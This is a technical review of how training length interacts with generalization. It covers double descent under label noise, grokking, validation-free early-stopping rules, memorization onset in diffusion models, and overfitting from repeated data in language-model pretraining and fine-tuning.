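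In the two larger networks, correctly classified test images had average activations much like those of correctly labelled training images, while the average activations of misclassified test images resembled those of mislabelled training images. Kubo and colleagues conclude that the networks process the two groups along different paths, so that one part can memorize errors while another recognizes objects.

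Some separation near the output is unavoidable, since a layer can't lead to two different answers if its activations are the same. A misclassified frog will resemble other frogs that the network has learned to call something else. The measurement is more useful for showing that the wrong labels were separated mostly in the later layers, starting thousands of epochs before the test loss recovered. Separation can't fully explain the second descent, since the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one but had no second descent.

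The recovery coincided more closely with a change in a single unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network. Around epoch 7,000, this unit became much more active than the others, eventually by more than ten times their root-mean-square activation. Its activation depended on what the photograph showed and hardly at all on the assigned label. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit helps compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest to memorize errors.

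So far this is only a correlation. The smaller networks also developed such units, shortly before epoch 1,000,000, without a second descent. A unit so close to the input can also be expected to respond to the image more than to the label, because the networks separate the mislabelled images mainly in later layers. A direct test would be to set the unit's output to zero and measure the test error again. Kubo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on language models, in which removing one weight connected to such an activation severely damaged the output.

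Another internal measure follows the error without clearly causing it. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports that convolutional networks' reliance on shape versus texture rose and fell in step with the test error when some labels were wrong. This reliance showed the same pattern without label noise, where researchers don't expect double descent in the test error, so a shift between shape and texture is not enough to make the error rise.

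### Separating the features from the final layer

Chou and colleagues, in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divided a network into two parts. The encoder, which contains every layer except the last, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its representation. The readout is the last layer, a matrix $W$ that turns the representation into a score for each class:

$$f(x)=W\phi(x).$$

Researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0, 10 or 20% of the labels wrong and saved 200 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they froze the encoder and trained a new readout, called a linear probe, with strong weight decay. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the encoder's representation contains useful information that the network's own readout does not use.

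They also used two measures of the representation itself. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions to which the representation can be randomly reduced with an even chance that a flat boundary still separates the classes. Lower values mean the classes are easier to separate. Label alignment measures how closely the similarities between images in the representation match the similarities between their labels. When alignment is high, a new readout would quickly make progress in learning those labels.

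With wrong labels in the training set, the measurements developed as follows:

- While the test accuracy was falling from its first peak, the probe's accuracy levelled off, the critical dimension rose and the label alignment fell.
- While the test accuracy was recovering, the representation became more closely aligned with the noisy training labels than with the correct labels.
- On correct labels, the probe was more accurate than the network for both training and test images.

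The probe's advantage agrees with Stephenson and Lee's experiment, in which replacing the last layer with a least-squares fit lowered the test error. Both results suggest that the features are better than the network's answers. But part of the probe's advantage could come from its strong weight penalty, which the original network lacked.

Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation first deteriorates and that the wrong labels then dominate the updates to the readout. This gives a reason for the fall in accuracy, but not for why the network later gets better at classifying new images if the wrong labels increasingly control the readout. One possible explanation, suggested by the findings of Kubo and colleagues, is that once the later layers have separated the mislabelled images from the rest, the representation matches the wrong labels more closely, and the readout can fit them with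 less harm to other images. No one has yet tested this in ResNet18.

The evidence that the representation deteriorates is also mixed. Chou and colleagues define deterioration as both falling probe accuracy and rising critical dimension, but probe accuracy only levelled off during the double descent. The useful information may still have been present but harder to extract.

Training on correct labels only removed both the double descent and the warning signs. The paper takes this as confirmation that the double descent comes from a non-standard training recipe, and classes it as spurious learning. The experiment supports the claim about the training recipe for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't justify calling the effect spurious. Many real datasets contain wrong labels, and the second descent is a real improvement on new images, whatever caused the earlier rise in error.

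These measurements only partly settle which layers learn quickly and which learn slowly. Kubo and colleagues' results suggest that later layers absorb most of the noise, which may help explain why Heckel and Yilmaz could remove double descent by using smaller step sizes in those layers. But Chou and colleagues treat everything below the last layer as one block, so their measurements can't show which of those layers improves during the recovery.

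### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set almost perfectly while its test accuracy stays near chance, and much later the test accuracy rises, often to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

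In both grokking and epoch-wise double descent, test performance improves late, after an ordinary patience rule would have stopped training. In the standard examples of grokking, however, all the labels are correct and test accuracy has no useful early peak. Power and colleagues considered the two distinct because the improvement in grokking comes far beyond the interpolation threshold.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that both result from patterns that a network learns at different speeds. They describe three kinds of pattern:

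- a heuristic, which the network learns quickly and which works on new examples;
- an overfitting pattern, which it learns somewhat later and which works badly on new examples;
- a slow pattern, which works well on new examples and which training eventually favours.

In their model, pattern $i$ correctly classifies a share $p_i(t)$ of the training examples at time $t$. This share follows an S-shaped curve up to a maximum $\gamma_i$. An example counts as learned if at least one pattern fits it, so the training accuracy is

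$$1-\prod_i\big(1-p_i(t)\big).$$

Each pattern also has a score for how well it works on new examples. If several patterns fit an example, the model averages their scores, except that the slow pattern overrides the others wherever it applies.

Suppose the heuristic and the slow pattern always work on new examples and the overfitting pattern never does. Changing only the maximum shares that the heuristic and the slow pattern can fit then gives either phenomenon:

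| Patterns learned so far | Test accuracy if the heuristic fits 60% and the slow pattern 80% | Test accuracy if the heuristic fits 2% and the slow pattern 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 60% | 2% |
| Heuristic and overfitting pattern | 30% | 1% |
| All three | 86% | 100% |

The middle column shows double descent, and the right-hand column shows grokking. In both, the training accuracy reaches 100% in the second row.

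The result depends heavily on the assumption that the slow pattern overrides the others. Without it, the final test accuracies would be only 54% and 50%, and accuracy in the double-descent example would never return to its first peak. The model therefore shows that one description can fit both curves, but it assumes that training comes to favour the pattern that generalizes, and why this happens is what most needs explaining.

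Davies and colleagues found evidence for the heuristic. Early in training on division, their transformer learned that zero divided by anything is zero. That rule alone would give a test accuracy of about 2%, compared with about 1% for guessing. The accuracy rose slightly above chance, fell below it as the network overfitted, and rose again when the network grokked. A run that looks like pure grokking can thus contain a very small double descent, which is easier to see in the loss. They also showed that grokking can occur as model size increases, with larger transformers generalizing where smaller ones only memorized.

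Davies and colleagues see further support in work by Liu and colleagues, who made a simple network grok sooner by using a larger step size for one part of it. This resembles Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-wise experiments. Weight decay is harder to fit into a single account because it usually speeds up grokking but can keep the slow features from ever being learned in the linear model of Pezeshki and colleagues. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorization.

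Other unified accounts use different quantities. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures a network's effective number of parameters separately on training and test inputs. In both grokking and double descent over model size, the two numbers diverged as test error improved beyond the point where networks fit the training data perfectly. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) describes a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, but it also explains double descent over model size rather than training time.

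Measurements from 2026 are evidence against a single mechanism for grokking and epoch-wise double descent. Chou and colleagues studied grokking in modular addition, combining permutations, and finding the parity of three hidden bits. The critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. Roughly 20 to 80% of its total fall on the training data, and 5 to 50% on the test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. The representation was therefore improving during this long delay, while the readout favoured the training examples. In double descent with wrong labels, by contrast, the critical dimension rose while test accuracy was falling.

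The two phenomena also differ in whether the network can discard what it memorized. A network that has learned modular addition no longer needs memorized answers, because the general rule fits every training example. When 30% of the labels are wrong, no general rule can fit them all, and Kubo and colleagues' largest network still remembered the wrong labels as its error fell again.

Grokking may have more than one cause. Chou and colleagues re-examined a published example with handwritten digits, in which the weights started at six times their usual size and the network trained on only 1,000 images. Before the test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, unlike in the arithmetic tasks. With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both changes disappeared. Different learning speeds plausibly contribute to both grokking and double descent,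 but the same late rise in accuracy can follow different changes inside a network.

### Stopping without validation labels

Holding out a validation set leaves less data for training, and wrong labels in that set make the validation error harder to interpret. Several groups have therefore looked for measurements inside the network that show when to stop training.

One candidate is how often two networks disagree when they are trained in the same way from different random seeds. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that the share of unlabelled images on which two such networks disagree is close to their test error. It proves that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are collectively well calibrated. Suppose that, for each image in some group, 90% of networks trained this way answer "frog" and 10% answer "toad", and that 90% of these images are frogs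 and the other 10% are toads. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$. A single randomly chosen network is wrong with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9$, which is also 18%.

The experiments used fully trained networks, so they don't show that disagreement could locate a minimum in the test error during training. With wrong labels, two networks trained on the same data might also learn the same mistakes and agree on them. If Zhang, Wu and Xiong are right that variance in the answers follows the test error, disagreement should fall during the second descent. But if the steadily rising variance that Heckel and Yilmaz measured also appears in the networks' answers, disagreement would keep growing while the test error falls.

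*Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani, 2022) compares the weights of two networks instead of their predictions. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the two random starting weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, and training turns them towards the same direction. The distance between their directions drops steeply and then flattens, and the method stops training near the bend. In deep networks, the two last layers receive different features, so the method first calculates which last-layer weights would give the second network's predictions from the first network's features.

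Vardasbi and colleagues tested this method on two image datasets with wrong labels and two datasets for ranking search results. Its test results, averaged over a wide range of step sizes, were better than those of the competing methods in almost all cases. The method requires training two networks. After the bend, the distance approaches zero, so it doesn't indicate a second descent.

Yuan and colleagues need only one network. Their method, Label Wave, counts the training images whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next:

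$$\mathrm{PC}_t=\#\{i:\hat y_i^{\,t}\neq\hat y_i^{\,t-1}\}.$$

It smooths this count over several epochs and stops at the first local minimum, which tends to come just before the network starts fitting many wrong labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary training gave these test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Stopping method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, 5% of the data | 80.29% | 49.69% |
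| Validation set, 30% of the data | 77.38% | 43.65% |
| Label Wave | 81.61% | 50.96% |

Label Wave also beat validation sets of every size when combined with each of six training methods designed for noisy labels, though in one case by only 0.2 percentage points. Some of the gain comes from training on all the data. Across many other datasets, networks and noise levels, the model Label Wave chose was within one percentage point of the best accuracy in the run. In two of these comparisons, its reported accuracy is higher than the reported maximum, so differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much.

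Other signals come from the gradients. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, used local gradient statistics to decide when to stop and found this workable for linear models and neural networks. *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping* (2021) measures how much the gradients from different batches differ and stops training after this difference has increased five times. It reports better results than five-fold cross-validation, and greater accuracy than stopping by validation loss when the data contained wrong labels. Zhang, Wu and Xiong propose a related measure, the variation among the updates that different batches would produce at the same step. They report that it correlates well with the test error, including in settings with double descent.

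Most of these rules are triggered by the first sign of overfitting, so they would select the first minimum of the test error even if a later one were better. Waiting for Label Wave's count of changed predictions to fall again would not help, because predictions also stabilize when a network has finished memorizing and its test error stays high.

*Decoupled Descent* (2026) changes the training algorithm so that the training error tracks the test error. One version of its stopping rule ends training when the next update would no longer help, so it too can stop before a second descent. Another version saves models throughout a long run and picks the one with the lowest training error. If the tracking holds, this version can find a better second minimum without a validation set, but only after the long run finishes.

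## Evidence from diffusion models and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, which can fit every training label and still predict well on new images. But diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, come closer to copying their training images the better they fit them. A related problem arises for language models when developers run short of new text and train on the same text many times.

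### What a perfect fit would produce

Each training example for a diffusion model starts as a clean image $x$. The training program picks a noise level $t$ and mixes the image with random noise $\xi$, which has one independent standard normal number per pixel:

$$z=e^{-t}x+\sqrt{\Delta_t}\,\xi,\qquad \Delta_t=1-e^{-2t}.$$

The network receives $z$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. The mixture is almost the clean image at $t=0.01$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, and is nearly pure noise at large $t$. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network predicts.

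Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean image. When the loss covers only the $n$ training images, the best possible guess is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat x(z)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-e^{-t}x_i\|^2}{2\Delta_t}\Big).$$

At $t=0.01$, a training image whose squared distance from $z$ is 1 larger than another's gets a weight about $10^{11}$ times smaller. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on the nearest training image, and generation ends at that image. The network overfits to the particular images that happen to be in the training set, and wrong labels play no part in this.

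### The time between good images and copies

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when each stage begins. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, on greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, 32 by 32 pixels in size. The main network had 4 million weights, and the training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images. At 40 points during training they generated 10,000 images and made two measurements:

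- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.
- The share of copies counts generated images whose distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of their distance to the second nearest.

The FID reached its low level after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 updates per training image. For 1,024 images, that is about 307,000 updates, so training could stop between 100,000 and 307,000 updates and give good images that were not copies. In one such run, the network produced no copies at 190,000 updates, but by 1.62 million updates, 47.2% of its images were copies.

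By the same arithmetic, there is no safe interval with 128 training images, because copying would begin at about 38,000 updates, before the generated images are good. The interval opens at roughly 330 training images and widens steadily as the number grows. With 32,768, copying would begin at about 9.8 million updates, but in that run the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million.

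The test loss starts to rise some time before the first copies appear, and the gap between the two also grows with the size of the training set. So an ordinary patience rule on held-out images would tend to stop training before copying starts.

### Why more images delay memorization

One possible explanation, which seems obvious, is that the network starts to copy an image after seeing it often enough. With batches of 512 images, training for 300 updates per training image shows the network each image about 154,000 times, regardless of how many images there are.

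Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether the number of repetitions determines when copying starts. They used training sets of 128 to 512 images and put the whole set into every batch, so each image appeared exactly once per update. The number of updates before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images, so 512 images took about four times as many repetitions as 128. If the number of repetitions determined the onset, copying would have started at the same update for every set.

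Marion and Wu found results that fit the repetition explanation better. They trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 images, and the number of updates before memorization fell in inverse proportion to the batch size. In that range, memorization therefore began after a fixed number of repetitions. Both results can hold if larger batches eventually stop reducing the number of updates, but neither study covers both small and full batches on the same data. The full-batch control shows that repetition alone isn't enough, but repetition may still contribute.

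When Bonnaire and colleagues varied network width by a factor of four, from 1 million to 16 million weights, the time to good images and the time to copying both fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. Doubling the main network's width would move the interval between these times to about 47,000–154,000 updates for 1,024 training images. The ratio between the two times stays the same, so training must stop earlier for a wider network, but a safe interval doesn't require a larger training set. Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge that three widths are a small basis for a scaling law.

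To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues solved a random-features model like that of Bodin and Macris, on Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions. As in linear regression, the eigenvalues of a fixed matrix set the learning speeds. With $p$ random features, a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes a time of order $p/(d\,\Delta_t\lambda)$. When $p$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the directions that matter fall into two groups:

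| | Number of directions | Eigenvalue | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared structure of the data | About $d$ | Of order $p/d$ | Independent of $n$ |
| Details of the training set | About $n$ | About $v^2p/n$ | Proportional to $n$ |

Here $v$ is a constant that depends on the activation function and the noise level. The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss. Adding training images lowers the eigenvalues of the second group but doesn't change those of the first, so the first group is learned in a fixed time and the second in a time that grows with $n$. The size of the network cancels in this limit, so the calculation doesn't explain why wider U-Nets train faster.

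### Independent results with images and text

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportional growth. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. For 16,384 images, the FID was lowest (5.4) around the onset of memorization, when none of the generated images were copies.

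Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that the early stage is real generalization. They trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and generated images from both with the same random numbers. Before memorization, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, so they must have learned from features that both sets shared. Once memorization began, the faces diverged and each network's output moved towards its own training set.

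Favero and colleagues found the same law in a diffusion model for text, which hides random characters and learns to fill them in. Their explanation is also similar. To copy its training examples, a network must learn a narrow correction around each one that pulls nearby inputs towards it. Each correction affects only one example's share of the loss, which shrinks as the training set grows. They show that the time needed to fit these corrections grows at least in proportion to the number of examples for kernel methods.

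A model stopped before it memorizes may also have learned only part of the structure in its data. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sentences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With a moderate number of sentences, the model began memorizing when it had learned only the lowest levels. Stopping there avoids copies but leaves the higher-level rules unlearned, and in that experiment only more data solved the problem.

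### Other reasons why diffusion models don't copy

Marion and Wu review several other proposed causes. A network may be too small to represent the fit that reproduces every training image. The architecture may favour some solutions, since convolutional networks process all parts of an image in the same way and rely mainly on small neighbourhoods. The loss may favour smooth solutions that follow the general shape of the data.

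Large step sizes are another possible explanation, which Marion and Wu had studied earlier with two co-authors. Near a minimum with curvature $s$, each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1-\eta s|$. If $s$ is larger than $2/\eta$, the distance grows and gradient descent cannot converge to that minimum. The lowest point of a diffusion model's training loss usually has very high curvature, so a large enough step size prevents gradient descent from converging to it.

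In their CIFAR-10 runs, larger step sizes and smaller batches both improved the best image quality reached before memorization. But these gains appeared midway through training, and the theory describes where training can end. The step size evidently also helps earlier, in a way the theory doesn't cover.

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models rarely copy their training images because developers stop training long before copying begins, and that the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. This is plausible for most images, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, reproduced some of its training images, so a large dataset evidently doesn't prevent all copying.

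### A second descent in image quality but not in the usual loss

In the loss curves of Bonnaire and colleagues and of Favero and colleagues, held-out loss falls and then rises, with no second descent, which supports early stopping as a form of regularization. The random-features model gives a reason for the missing second descent. Its slow directions contain only details of the training set, so learning them can only raise held-out loss. In the regression example of Heckel and Yilmaz, by contrast, the slow feature carried useful signal, so learning it late lowered the error again.

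Marion and Wu saw double descent in image quality on CIFAR-10, in a run on 2,048 images. It appeared in both the FID and a second measure of the distance to real images. The distances to the training images and to the test images moved together, which one would not expect if the network had overfitted and then recovered. Marion and Wu point out that the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues have the same shape, most visibly for 1,024 images.

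Marion and Wu tested whether different learning speeds could explain these curves. They examined the loss at separate noise levels to see whether a network learns to remove heavy noise, which hides the broad structure, before it learns to remove light noise. They found no meaningful pattern and left the cause open. The second fall has limited practical value because these distances can't distinguish new images from copies of training images, so a network that has memorized its training set can still score well.

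Urfin and colleagues found double descent in the loss itself, but they gave each training image a fixed set of $m$ noise patterns, whereas ordinary training draws new noise every time. The network can then fit every noisy example exactly, and the loss peaks at a network size that grows with both $n$ and $m$. Past the peak, the variance falls, as it does in regression. The bias keeps rising, however, because larger networks come closer to the solution that copies the training images. For the fully trained networks, the loss settled above its first minimum.

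With early stopping, the peak in test loss disappeared and the loss fell steadily as the networks grew. A large network stopped at its lowest test loss did better than any fully trained small network. Early stopping here made the extra capacity useful, as well as limiting the damage from training too long. The stopping time was chosen using the test loss, so the measured gain is somewhat optimistic.

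### Repeated text in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its training text often contains duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat good sources on purpose. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of repetition by training transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text was new, and the rest was a small subset shown repeatedly. In one series, repeats always supplied 10% of the tokens, but the subset could be 1% of the total repeated 10 times, 0.1% repeated 100 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

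"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" expresses the damage from repeated text as a loss of effective model size. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million weights perform about as well as one with 400 million weights trained only on new text, although 90% of the larger model's training text was still new. Fewer or more repeats did less harm.

In this study, double descent therefore occurs over training time as well as over the amount of repetition. When 90% of the tokens were repeats and the repeated subset appeared between 100 and 10,000 times, the test loss of a single 800-million-parameter model fell, rose and fell again during training. When 50% were repeats, the loss reached a long plateau instead of rising. Repetition did the most harm at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, which resembles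 the peak near the interpolation threshold in image classifiers.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorization competes with general prediction for the model's capacity. They measure loss in nats per token, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of roughly 2.0 and one with 400 million roughly 2.2. If memorizing the repeated 10% costs the larger model half its effective size, its average training loss is

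$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98,$$

which is still slightly below 2.0. Memorization thus lowers the training loss even though it makes the model much worse on new text. A large subset repeated twice is too big to memorize, and a tiny one repeated 1,000 times takes up little capacity, so the damage is greatest in between.

When 3% of the training tokens were repeated data, at the most harmful repetition rate, the model's effective size fell by at most 15% as measured by test loss, but by up to a factor of three as measured by a test of copying a paragraph from earlier in the text. Repetition also damaged induction heads, pairs of components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This supports the idea that memorization displaced general abilities, though it doesn't show how the model recovers later.

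The training-time curve differs from epoch-wise double descent on CIFAR-10 in that the model kept receiving new text throughout training. Even when 90% of the training tokens were repeats, the model saw 10 billion new ones. The second descent could come partly from this new text instead of from further training on the old. The curve is better evidence that a rise in test loss can be temporary than that training longer on a fixed dataset will reverse it.

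### When the held-out loss turns upwards

Several recent studies repeat the entire training set, which is closer to the classical setting. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers on fixed samples of web text without weight decay. For a model with 85 million weights, the validation loss was lowest after about 14 epochs with 10 million tokens and about 9 epochs with 100 million. With 100 million tokens, the best stopping point fell from 21 epochs for the smallest models to 6 for the largest, which had 680 million weights. After the best stopping point, the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling.

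Other experiments give similar results:

- In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 and rose without interruption until the run ended at epoch 100.
- In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best number of epochs appeared to drop from 8 for the two smaller models to 4 for the two larger ones.
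- In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), four passes through the data caused no overfitting, but 128 did when most of the training consisted of next-token prediction.

None of these results includes a recovery, but the runs may be too short to show one. The 40-epoch runs of Yang and colleagues took about 30,000 updates, far fewer than many of the CIFAR-10 runs. A second descent after several hundred epochs is still possible, although the loss would have to fall a long way.

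Yang and colleagues trained several models independently on the same text and averaged their scores for each possible next token. Averaging reduced the late rise in loss, which gives a clue about its cause. It also moved the best stopping point later, by a factor of about 1.45 for four models. The four-model average had a validation loss 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than a single larger model trained with the same compute.

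Averaging mainly removes variance between models, so variance must cause much of the late rise in loss. The part of the loss that averaging could remove grew about tenfold by epoch 40. This resembles the steadily growing variance that Heckel and Yilmaz measured in an image classifier, but here bias did not later improve and bring the loss down again. The improvement from averaging can't measure errors that all the models learned from the same text.

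Text diffusion models overfit later than ordinary language models. They hide a different random selection of tokens on each pass over the data, so each repetition is somewhat different. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 480 epochs on a billion tokens, and its scores on two benchmarks were still not clearly levelling off. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, overfitting still appeared when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports 24,000 runs in which validation loss eventually rose for every model size and amount of data, and fits a U-shaped formula to the results.

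### Loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions

A language model can keep getting better at tasks after its validation loss starts to rise. Ni and colleagues trained an ordinary language model with a billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving after its validation loss started rising.

A model's loss can rise without its accuracy falling, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the lowest loss. For example, the correct answer to a question might have a loss of 2.0 and a wrong one 3.0, and further training might raise these to 2.5 and 4.0. The model now gives the correct answer a lower probability, but its margin over the wrong one has grown from 1.0 to 1.5. Ni and colleagues found that, on average, losses on correct and incorrect answers both rose while the gap between them kept widening.

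This makes validation loss a less reliable stopping rule, but training still needs one because accuracy also fell eventually in some of the runs, usually much later than validation loss began to rise. The results may not carry over to stronger models, since even the text diffusion model scored only 33% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

The gap between loss and accuracy is larger in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and divided it differently between examples and epochs. The average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science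 questions was:

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo3-7B, validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, while accuracy more than doubled and then levelled off. Stopping based on validation loss alone would have produced a much worse model. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping instead once the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. For the two Qwen models, accuracy fell with further repetition, so stopping still mattered.

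Each row of the table is a separate run with its own schedule of step sizes, and the number of examples changes along with the number of epochs. The table therefore doesn't show how a single model's accuracy changes during training. However, more epochs also helped in another experiment that kept the number of examples fixed. Training Olmo3-7B on 1,600 solutions written by a stronger model for 16 epochs instead of 4 increased its average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%.

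Part of the gain comes from the model finishing more of its answers, which has little to do with better reasoning. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer can't be correct, so repetition may have helped largely by teaching the model to stop. The validation loss is hardly affected by this change because it averages over all tokens.

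*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that beyond about two epochs of fine-tuning, validation loss rose, scores on the trained task stayed level, and the ability to follow general instructions declined in about half the cases. For Qwen3-8B trained on customer support, the score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition caused less forgetting than training on more examples, but they measured forgetting with MMLU, which tests knowledge by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. A model could keep that knowledge and still become worse at following instructions, so the best stopping point depends on which abilities the developer measures.

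### Labels from a weaker model

Early stopping may also help when the training labels come from a weaker model and some are wrong. Burns and colleagues studied this setting in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. According to Kopiczko and colleagues' summary of that work, a student can at first do better than its teacher but get worse with prolonged training on the teacher's labels. Kopiczko and colleagues saw a similar pattern when Olmo3-7B learned from solutions by a teacher with only 0.6 billion weights. They measured the share of problems that the student solved in at least one of several attempts, and the best share fell from 54.0% to 49.5% when the training budget rose from 6,400 to 25,600 updates. With a teacher of 8 billion weights, it rose from 55.0% to 66.6%. This is only indirect evidence for early stopping, because the larger budget also brought more examples and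 each result came from a separate run. The student's average accuracy with the weak teacher barely changed, from 21.6% to 20.8%. The student also learned about as well from the stronger teacher's solutions that ended in a wrong answer as from those that ended in a right one. Choosing when to stop is harder here than with random label noise, which on average doesn't move the minima of the validation curve. A weaker model's mistakes follow patterns that the student can learn, so copying them would improve the student's score on a validation set labeled by the same teacher. Finding the best moment to stop therefore requires at least some labels from a more reliable source.
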